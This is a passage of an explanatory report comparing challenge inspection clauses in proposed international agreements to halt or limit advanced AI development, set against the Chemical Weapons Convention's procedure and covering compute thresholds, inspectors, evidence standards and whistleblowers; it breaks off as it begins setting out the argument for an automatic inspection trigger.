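# Challenge inspection provisions in proposed international AI agreements

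## What a challenge inspection is and why an AI agreement might need one

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site where one party to a treaty suspects another of breaking it. By joining the treaty, each state agrees in advance to admit the inspectors, whether or not it has declared the site. The standard example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and AI safety organisations have proposed international agreements on advanced AI, and a few of these proposals include a challenge inspection right.

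The two fullest texts date from 2025, and both are linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the ISIA draft"), on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the coalition draft"; Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

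### Other ways of checking on a state

A routine inspection is a scheduled or recurring visit to a facility that the state has declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, make these visits to military and industrial sites to check whether the declarations are accurate, according to OPCW background text in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations.

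Continuous monitoring leaves people or instruments at the declared site between visits. The ISIA draft relies heavily on it. Its agency could post inspectors at a data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun a computation the operator has declared at its own facility and check whether the result matches.

National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor other states from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The ISIA draft also includes cyber collection and thermal imaging. It prohibits each party from interfering with the others' collection and from deliberate concealment.

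A challenge inspection is for cases where outsiders suspect a site and can settle the suspicion only by looking inside. Routine inspection and continuous monitoring both start from a list that the host state wrote. National technical means can cover places that aren't on the list, but they can't show what is inside a building.

### The units and the thresholds

Both AI drafts work mainly through hardware, so describing them requires a few computing terms. An AI chip is a processor designed primarily for the calculations that AI systems need. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, or other computers, with their power and cooling. A training run is a computation that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations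 (FLOP).

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may train only under supervision. The coalition draft requires approval and monitoring, while the ISIA draft requires a report before the run starts and lets the run proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Neither draft requires permission below 10^22 FLOP. The ISIA draft also caps post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10^23 FLOP.

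These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10^24, so training either one again from scratch would be illegal. They chose conservative figures because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. The ISIA draft comes with a warning that many of its numbers are best guesses.

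The drafts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and both drafts require states to declare every such cluster and accept monitoring of it. Under the ISIA draft, chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough to form a covered cluster. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move all their covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, which they would then update at least every 90 days.

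Sixteen H100s, the hardware line, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full theoretical speed, so they would take about two years to reach the training line of 10^24 operations. Real clusters run slower. At half speed, the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the run would take four years. A single cluster small enough to escape declaration is therefore a slow way to break the ban. A thousand H100s at half speed would reach 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. At the ISIA draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, those thousand chips would cost some $31 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

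### The undeclared data centre

Suppose a state declares nine data centres but runs an undeclared tenth one in a disused factory. Inspectors could monitor every chip in the nine around the clock and learn nothing about the tenth. A satellite might detect its waste heat, or an employee might report it. The ISIA draft lists "undeclared datacenters" among the things whistleblowers should disclose. But this evidence may not show whether the machines inside are training a forbidden model or storing a bank's records. Inspectors would have to enter the building to find out.

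Both drafts would track new AI chips from the point of manufacture, and if tracking were complete, a state would have no chips to put in the tenth data centre. But this tracking would miss chips that manufacturers sold before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to find those through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. How much an agreement needs challenge inspections therefore depends on how far one trusts the other methods. Inspections also depend on someone already suspecting a site.

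There is a second reason to want the right, and it concerns the innocent. The ISIA draft allows parties to respond to credible evidence of prohibited development with what it calls Protective Actions, which run from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A state that faces a false accusation under such a treaty has a strong interest in some quick and credible way to show that the building is harmless. (The Chemical Weapons Convention describes the inspected state's efforts to demonstrate its compliance as a right as well as an obligation.)

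### The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure

The convention's challenge inspection is the natural comparison for the AI drafts because it is a detailed procedure that 193 states have accepted. Its core is Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Any state party may request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another party's territory or in any other place under that party's jurisdiction or control. It sends the request simultaneously to the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff. The request must identify the provisions at issue and set out the information behind the suspicion. Preparations begin once the Director-General has checked that the request is complete.

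The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. Because Article IX sets the threshold as a share of all members, not of votes cast, a member that is absent or abstains in effect helps the inspection proceed.

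Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. Most of its deadlines run from when the inspection team arrives at the point of entry, the place where it enters the country.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the inspected state the request and the location of the site |
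| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspected state has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspected state gives access inside the requested perimeter |

The period between 36 and 108 hours allows time for a dispute over the perimeter. If the two sides disagree, they have 72 hours at the site to negotiate. After that, the host's version becomes final, though it must enclose the whole area that the requesting state named. With the minimum notice, a host that uses every hour can keep inspectors out of the buildings for 120 hours, or five days, after it learns where they are going. Inspectors get into most declared facilities much sooner, because the team must reach the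 perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before access may take no more than three hours. The slower timetable therefore applies to undeclared sites, which would be the main concern in an AI agreement.

During the wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They may log and photograph the traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but the Verification Annex exempts people on foot and personal passenger cars. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees.

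Inside the perimeter, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host shield secrets as long as the inspectors can still settle the question. The two sides negotiate what the team will see and do. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional obligations on property and searches, and it may take the measures necessary to protect national security. The Verification Annex lists some permitted measures, such as clearing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers, and asking inspectors to pick a sample of buildings at random. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to a part of the site. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspicion, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

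Much of this would carry over to a data centre, but the permission to log off computers would not transfer easily. A chemical inspector may lose little when computers are logged off, whereas an AI inspector needs to see what they are doing.

The inspectors report facts, and the Executive Council judges whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can take measures to restore compliance and make recommendations to the conference of all the parties. If it finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost.

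### A procedure that no state has used

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state party requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, and states have asked for other kinds of mission instead.

States also have a milder option under Article IX, which lets them ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from another state. That state then has 10 days to answer. If the doubt persists after 60 days, the requesting state may call for a special session of the full conference. In 60 days, the thousand-chip cluster above could complete two prohibited training runs and start a third. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request for clarification that France and other states submitted in March 2026.

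Sudan is the current test. The United States formally determined in May 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, and press investigations later described a secret production programme. In September 2026 the OPCW told the newspaper The National (2026) that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification. According to the newspaper, any party could still request a challenge inspection. The newspaper's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reported that in late November the case was still at the clarification stage and the Director-General was waiting for the findings of Sudan's national investigation.

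The convention's text on challenge inspections was carefully negotiated, but there is no record of how it works in practice. Even the short notice depends on arrangements that many members have not made. The OPCW reported that, by the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 states parties had yet to designate a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies that an inspection team could use.

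The coalition draft nonetheless names this mechanism as its model. The ISIA draft has the same main organs as the convention, down to the titles of the Executive Council and the Director-General. Neither one simply copies the procedure, though, and small changes in wording can turn a right that any state can exercise into one that a few governments control. Five questions bring out the differences between the proposals:

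1. Who may ask for an inspection?
2. Who approves it, or can stop it?
3. How fast do the inspectors get in?
4. What access do they have once inside?
5. What are the consequences for a state that refuses, or that the inspectors find in violation?

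## Which proposals contain a challenge inspection right

Several of the AI agreements that researchers have proposed since 2023 include inspections, but the word covers quite different powers. The proposals fall into four groups, according to how far their text goes:

- Written clause: the text gives inspectors access to suspected sites at short notice and sets out at least part of the procedure.
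- Named right: the authors propose challenge inspections but leave the procedure open.
- Known sites only: outsiders may inspect or audit a data centre or developer that the parties already know about.
- No inspections: the text relies on other controls, or calls for verification without providing for visits.

Among the proposals described here, only the ISIA draft and the coalition draft have a written clause.

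### Lessons from undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear arms control shows why it matters whether inspectors can visit sites that states have not declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have verified non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on declared facilities, and its system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system.

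The stronger version relies on Additional Protocols, which states accept on top of their basic inspection agreements. These make it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site, and the IAEA has done so far more often under them. Baker found no known major failure under this system, or under the strongest systems for the other two kinds of agreement. That record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations and would omit any that went undetected.

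Baker's report is a study of precedents and contains no treaty clause of its own. It groups challenge inspections with other methods that can detect activity outside declared facilities, such as satellites, human sources and intelligence sharing. For AI, Baker focuses on verification mechanisms built into advanced chips, with inspections to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. An appendix describes a scheme for detecting chips at undeclared locations, which Baker labels hypothetical and not a policy suggestion.

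### The ISIA draft

The ISIA draft accompanies the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The draft is meant to illustrate useful provisions, and it states that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. It anticipates that several treaties would cover these provisions in practice, and it leaves most of the detail to annexes that are not fully written.

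Article X sets out the challenge inspection right, beginning "The ISIA may conduct challenge inspections of suspected sites upon credible information". The information must concern "dangerous AI activities", which the ISIA draft defines as activities that substantially increase the risk of someone creating a superintelligence. This includes the precursors that the treaty restricts, such as oversized training runs, unregistered chips and banned research.

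Six short subparagraphs follow, covering the request, the vote, the deadline for access, the choice of inspectors, an annual limit and the protection of secrets. The clause is about 250 words long and outlines a procedure with little of the detail found in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The right also appears in three other articles. Article III gives the Executive Council the power to approve challenge inspections. Article V allows the agency to use them while states are moving their chips into declared facilities, when a state could most easily hold some back. Article XI lets a state request one if it is not satisfied with another state's explanation of a suspicious event.

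The ISIA draft's sixteen defined terms do not include "suspected site". But the phrase must cover undeclared buildings, because otherwise the clause would add little to the agency's powers over declared facilities.

### The coalition draft

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, all of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published the coalition draft in November 2025 as an appendix to a longer report. They aim to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. They refer to earlier work on verification for methods of locating AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. This work includes a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with contributors from institutions including Harvard,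 Stanford and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Much of the coalition draft's challenge inspection clause matches the ISIA draft word for word, but the opening differs: "Challenge inspections of suspected sites may be conducted upon credible information". It names no inspector because the parties carry out inspections themselves, using their own resources, including their intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) sets standards, keeps lists of approved inspectors and coordinates. The parties also have the power to conduct challenge inspections during the consolidation of chips, which the ISIA draft gives to the agency. The coalition draft requires only "a team of inspectors" rather than a team of agency officials.

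The two drafts therefore differ on who carries out inspections, as arms control treaties long have. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied them 47.4% of the time.

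Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate. A large membership cannot easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and an accused state would find it harder to dismiss the findings of a neutral body as political. They describe the historical precedent as strong, but by their own figure a little under half of multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors, which is enough to show that they are common but not that they are the norm.

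The coalition draft uses a two-party style of inspection in an agreement meant to include nearly every country. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the United States and China will insist on verification based on their own analysis. They also want the two powers to give up as little autonomy as possible. The disadvantage for other members is that American or Chinese officials could inspect them, whereas the ISIA draft would send international civil servants. Both drafts give the inspected state some protection by requiring it to approve the inspectors.

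An agency would have its own trouble finding staff. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI companies would also want to hire the people best able to recognise a disguised training run. The coalition draft partly avoids this problem because its parties can draw on experts they already employ.

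### Suspected sites or covered facilities

MIRI's later *Summary* describes the coalition draft's challenge inspection right more narrowly, as "short-notice neutral examinations of covered facilities". If "covered facilities" means the declared buildings that hold covered chip clusters, inspectors would have no right to enter a secret facility, and the coalition draft would belong with the proposals that allow inspections only at known sites.

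Unlike MIRI's summary, the agreement's text refers to suspected sites and does not require the host state to have declared them. Scher and colleagues also list challenge inspections among the ways to find existing chips, which would make little sense if inspectors could visit only places where chips were already registered. MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, so the wording is probably a slip. But a negotiator who worked from it could unintentionally draft a much weaker clause, because it leaves out access to undeclared sites, the most important feature of the right.

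The agreement does not clearly support the word "neutral" either. The inspected party and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors, but nothing in the agreement prevents the inspectors from being officials of the requesting party.

The draft also describes its model imprecisely. Its notes attribute the mechanism to Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention in one place and Part IX in another, but the passage they quote is from Article IX. Under that article, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council stops it. In the coalition draft, parties "may request" an inspection, but its own Executive Council then considers whether to propose it, ask for more information or take no action. The ISIA draft has the same sequence.

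### Challenge inspections without a procedure

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions challenge inspections in only one sentence. The paper reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including their precedents and how a state might evade them. It describes methods that a future agreement could use but does not propose a treaty. Its fourth author, Peter Barnett, co-wrote the coalition draft a year later.

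The ten methods fall into three groups. States can use five of them without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require access. Location tracking and automatic reporting of misuse depend on the design of the chips. Challenge inspections appear under data centres, after periodic inspections and continuous monitoring, as a "final possible implementation" that could be "called for on short notice based on suspicions of noncompliance".

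Wasil and colleagues leave it unclear whether such an inspection could reach a hidden site. They define data centre inspections as visits to declared data centres, which would rule it out. But they also compare challenge inspections to the chemical weapons procedure, which applies to any location. (They refer to inspections that the OPCW has conducted, although no state had requested one by July 2025.)

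To detect hidden data centres, Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on the five methods that need no permission, and they describe how a state could evade each one. It could build underground and release the waste heat into a large body of water. It could put the data centre inside a power plant, where heavy electricity use would not attract notice, or buy the hardware through shell companies. It could make the chips domestically or use older ones to avoid leaving customs records, and it could keep the staff small to reduce the chance of a leak. Outsiders might then need a right of entry to confirm their suspicions. The paper leaves the powers of an international agency, its decision-making and the response to violations to future research.

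The Uppsala proposal also names the OPCW as a model but does not specify a challenge inspection right. It came from a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether an AI treaty is politically achievable and ask what inspection system one would need. They propose a new organisation that would follow the OPCW as an institution and borrow its technical design from the body set up to monitor the nuclear test ban, which runs a worldwide network of sensors.

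The system would have three parts. The first is a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, cloud usage patterns, and information that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspections, which would take place when these data showed anomalies or a member state requested one, with routine visits to the largest facilities. The third is a "challenge right", under which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

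The second and third parts are hard to tell apart, since an anomaly can lead to an inspection under either. The challenge right would probably differ by leaving no one any discretion, but the proposal does not state this. It also does not specify whether the right extends to undeclared sites. The monitoring could point to such sites, since a factory with no registered chips but the electricity demand of a data centre would stand out in power-grid data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger settings and access rules still need to be worked out.

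All ten clauses in their database that forbid interference with national technical means (states' own intelligence tools for monitoring compliance) come from two-party treaties, so they consider such a protection novel for a multilateral AI treaty. The ISIA draft includes one. However, Scher and colleagues find similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral but has not entered into force.

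### Inspections and audits of known developers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls for "whole-lab inspections" to support a joint slowdown by the United States and China. For a slowdown to work, each country would need to know what research the other's leading laboratories were doing. The article argues that these inspections could enforce fine-grained limits on AI development. It also suggests that, if competition in AI became unstable enough, the United States could start a deal by slowing its own development and offering a reciprocal audit, which China would have a strong incentive to accept.

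Inspectors can use a challenge inspection to establish whether a particular building holds a forbidden data centre, while a whole-lab inspection can reveal a new training method that needs far less computing power. They would miss such a method if they only counted chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty that would set a threshold of computing power above which development requires rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine developers' models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) also argues that developers can work under constraints that independent auditors can check.

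Audits of this sort start with a known developer, so they do not help with a data centre that nobody has reported. They can be more intrusive than a challenge inspection, because an auditor may spend months with a company's models and records. Both MIRI-linked drafts provide for auditors inside selected high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers, as well as the right to inspect suspected sites. In the coalition draft, the United States and China supply the auditors.

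### A treaty without inspections

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democratic countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, and eventually superintelligence, which is the opposite of what the MIRI-linked drafts aim for. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, and the appendix contains a plain-English treaty. The author describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

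The treaty gives no one a right to visit a site. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and they would have to accept "oversight to verify" that the training did not give the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project would keep certain benefits, such as a share of the profits, if they had "verifiably" not tried to train above that threshold without permission. The treaty does not explain how anyone would verify either condition.

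Inside the project, physical controls would partly replace inspections. The founding members would divide the data centres among their territories, and every member's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model. No single member could then easily take over the project, even if the others could not watch it closely. These controls would not cover data centres outside the project.

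The high threshold makes this omission less serious than it would be in the MIRI-linked drafts. A run of 10^27 operations is a thousand times larger than the limit in those drafts. At half of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need nearly eight months to complete it, and at the ISIA draft's price they would cost about $3 billion. A state would struggle to hide a site that large from satellites and customs officials. A thousand chips, enough to break the MIRI-linked drafts' limit in a few weeks, would be much easier to hide. The need for a challenge inspection right therefore depends partly on where an agreement sets its threshold, and it grows if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

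The voting rules would create a separate difficulty if Forethought added inspections. Enforcing the treaty, or declaring that a non-member is no longer in good standing, requires two-thirds of the votes. Votes are proportional to ownership shares, and the United States holds 52%. The other members together could not reach two-thirds, so they could not act on evidence against the United States without its consent.

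### The distance from official diplomacy

Researchers wrote all of these texts, and none is a government's negotiating position. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that the United States and China were not concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI acknowledges the same objection in its later summary but replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss or a surge of public support for regulation.

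MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the coalition draft in one step. Its summary describes a possible sequence:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking AI hardware at home, and they share limited information.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs.
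3. They negotiate verifiable limits on training and test verification methods together.
4. They turn these commitments into an international agreement, and other countries join.

The first two stages rely on promises, disclosure and notification. Joint tests of verification begin in the third stage, and a binding right to enter a suspected site could come no earlier than that.

The two full drafts differ on this gradual approach. The ISIA draft advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a full agreement, but they argue that stages reflect how states have reached past arms control agreements and allow some action now.

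The nuclear record partly supports the gradual approach. According to Baker, each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA's system began with research reactors and later expanded to cover all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends that governments start with a limited verification system for AI that includes legal powers to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.

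Governments have also accepted very intrusive inspections at declared sites. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The gradual approach is risky for undeclared sites. The IAEA's weakness there lasted until Iraq exposed it, and an AI agreement might not get a similar warning in time. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably did not exist when they wrote in 2025, but that this could change as governments come to see what superintelligence would mean for their security. A first agreement that covered only declared facilities would leave states free to build secret ones while the parties waited for the second. Baker's advice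 suggests that the first agreement could reduce this risk by including a narrow challenge inspection right, with few inspections allowed each year, which the parties could widen later.

### The proposals compared

The table covers the two full drafts, the two proposals that name a challenge inspection right, and Forethought's treaty. "Not stated" means the text has no rule on the point.

| | ISIA draft | Coalition draft | Wasil and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Forethought |
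|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of right | Written clause | Written clause | Named right | Named right | No inspections |
| Who may ask? | Any party; the Executive Council may also act on the agency's own analysis | Any party; the Executive Council may also act on the CTB's analysis | Not stated | Member states for on-site inspections; an automatic trigger for the challenge right | Not stated |
| Who approves? | A majority of the Executive Council | All members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
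| How fast do inspectors get in? | Within 24 hours of the agency's call | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | "Short notice", with no figure | Not stated | Not stated |
| What access do they have inside? | Not stated, beyond a duty to protect sensitive information | Not stated, beyond a duty to protect sensitive information | Possible checks of chips, logs and training records, with limits to protect secrets | Not stated | Not stated |
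| What follows refusal? | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows a proven violation? | More monitoring, loss of hardware, a call for sanctions or recommended Protective Actions | The same measures | Not stated | Not stated | Exclusion from AI-related trade for countries not in good standing |

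## Who may ask for an inspection and on what evidence

Under both MIRI-linked drafts, any member state may request a challenge inspection, even without a seat on the Executive Council. Article X of the ISIA draft also lets the Council open a case without a request. The agency's Information Consolidation division collects information submitted by states and individuals, and the Council may act on the division's analysis. The coalition draft has the same arrangement, with the division inside the CTB. In both drafts, the Council must vote before inspectors can go.

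Only a state can start a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafts let the Council act on staff analysis, so an inspection can begin without any government putting its name to an accusation. But they don't adapt the rule for approving inspectors, which requires the consent of both the inspected state and the party that called for the inspection. If no party called for it, then on a literal reading the inspected state alone approves the team and could reject anyone it expected to be thorough.

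A similar gap affects a state that wants to clear its own name. Neither draft limits requests to other states' territory, so a falsely accused government could apparently ask for an inspection of its own building. It would then be both the requesting and the inspected state, and its accusers might not trust inspectors that it alone had approved.

### Who cannot ask

Companies, individuals and non-parties have no right to request an inspection. The Director-General and their staff cannot request one either, though the staff can supply analysis.

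A chip maker that notices a suspicious order has to persuade a government to act or send the information to the agency. Individuals are in a similar position, but both drafts let them report to either the international body or any party to the agreement. An engineer on a secret project can therefore go to a foreign government that is willing to request an inspection.

The exclusion of non-parties matters most for Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and its records could help show where AI chips went. They expect Taiwan to follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to accept challenge inspections. Taiwan could not request inspections itself unless a side agreement allowed it. It could still contribute evidence, because the Council may seek information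 from non-parties.

### What counts as credible information

An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Neither draft defines "credible information" in Article X or in the definitions in Article II. Presumably the Council decides what is credible, since it considers "the information at hand". But the drafts do not specify whether one source is enough, or whether the requesting state must submit its evidence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

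Both AI drafts also leave unclear how precisely a request must locate the site, since they refer only to a "suspected site". An intelligence service may know that a shipment of chips reached an industrial district without knowing which building took it. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear test ban treaty would allow an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

Evidence of an undeclared chip cluster should be enough to meet the standard, because dangerous AI activities include keeping unregistered chips. The requesting state would not have to show what the chips were computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states can learn about each other's activities in broad terms from outside, such as their investments in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of the computations. If the standard required evidence of a training run, states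 could seldom meet it without an informant.

The drafts require "credible information" for an inspection and, in very similar language, "credible evidence" of prohibited development for Protective Actions such as military strikes. The coalition draft adds that Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. But if the two terms mean the same thing, a state with enough evidence to request an inspection might argue that it already has enough to attack. Defining a clearly lower standard for inspections would give states a reason to inspect before attacking.

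A court could develop the standard of evidence case by case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers international search warrants, which might need approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. A judge would have to apply some test to the evidence and could explain the decision, whereas Council members are free to vote according to their alliances. But the host country could reject any judge it thought likely to sign a warrant.

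### Intelligence from other states

Both drafts describe the parties' own intelligence gathering as a key source of information. Scher and colleagues do not propose an international spy agency, but they expect states to watch each other closely anyway because a rival's superintelligence would threaten them all. States have shared intelligence with an inspection body before. The IAEA used intelligence from member states on Iran's undeclared enrichment, and such intelligence led it to require a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

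Baker points out that intelligence is often suggestive but not decisive or internationally credible. A satellite image may be ambiguous, and documents from a national intelligence agency may be fake. Baker sees this as the reason to have challenge inspections, which can resolve the ambiguity. A treaty that required proof before an inspection would therefore defeat the inspection's purpose.

Some of the evidence may come from hacking, because national technical means include cyber collection. Each party must use these means in accordance with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither draft settles whether the Council may consider information a state obtained in breach of that rule.

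States may also hesitate to share evidence because it can reveal its source. Scher and colleagues recognise that the Information Consolidation division must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. Yet their draft requires the CTB to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering. A third country that submitted evidence against either power would therefore be disclosing it to that power through the CTB.

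### Whistleblowers

Insiders can report activity that satellites cannot detect, such as work inside a military facility. Both drafts protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Parties must prevent retaliation and offer asylum. Contract terms that forbid such reports would be void.

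These protections address a common problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and only 13% sought anonymity. The cases include only people who came forward, so they can't show how many others stayed silent or how often anonymity would have changed their minds. But the share of employees suggests that few people outside a secret data centre would be likely to report it.

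The coalition draft's information-sharing rule is particularly dangerous for whistleblowers inside American and Chinese projects. The CTB must protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but it must also give both governments all the information it receives. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the CTB would have to send her account to Beijing. Even without her name, the account might identify her if she worked in a team of thirty. She could report anonymously or go to another government, but the conflict between these requirements would still deter the witnesses who matter most to the agreement.

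Payment might persuade more people to speak. Scher cites the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a direct model. It pays 10–30% of the sanctions the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The coalition draft leaves payment out because, according to its notes, states may see it as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. The US regulator also pays from fines, and neither draft gives the international body fines to draw on.

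### Declarations and supplier records

A state's own declarations can be evidence against it if they conflict with other records. Suppose a state's register lists 8,000 chips, but the manufacturer's sales records show that 9,000 entered the country. The missing thousand would justify questions even without evidence from satellites or informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could also help reveal hidden sites. News reports and social media posts could do the same.

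Such records are more useful for identifying chips' owners than their locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but to leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

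An international agreement would do better, because it could compel owners to report. In a post defending the coalition draft, a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring. That would be enough for 10 to 500 clusters of a thousand chips, each of which could break the drafts' training limit in about three weeks.

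### The argument for an automatic trigger

Good evidence is of little use if no state is willing to act on it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that start automatically for this reason. Their argument has four steps:

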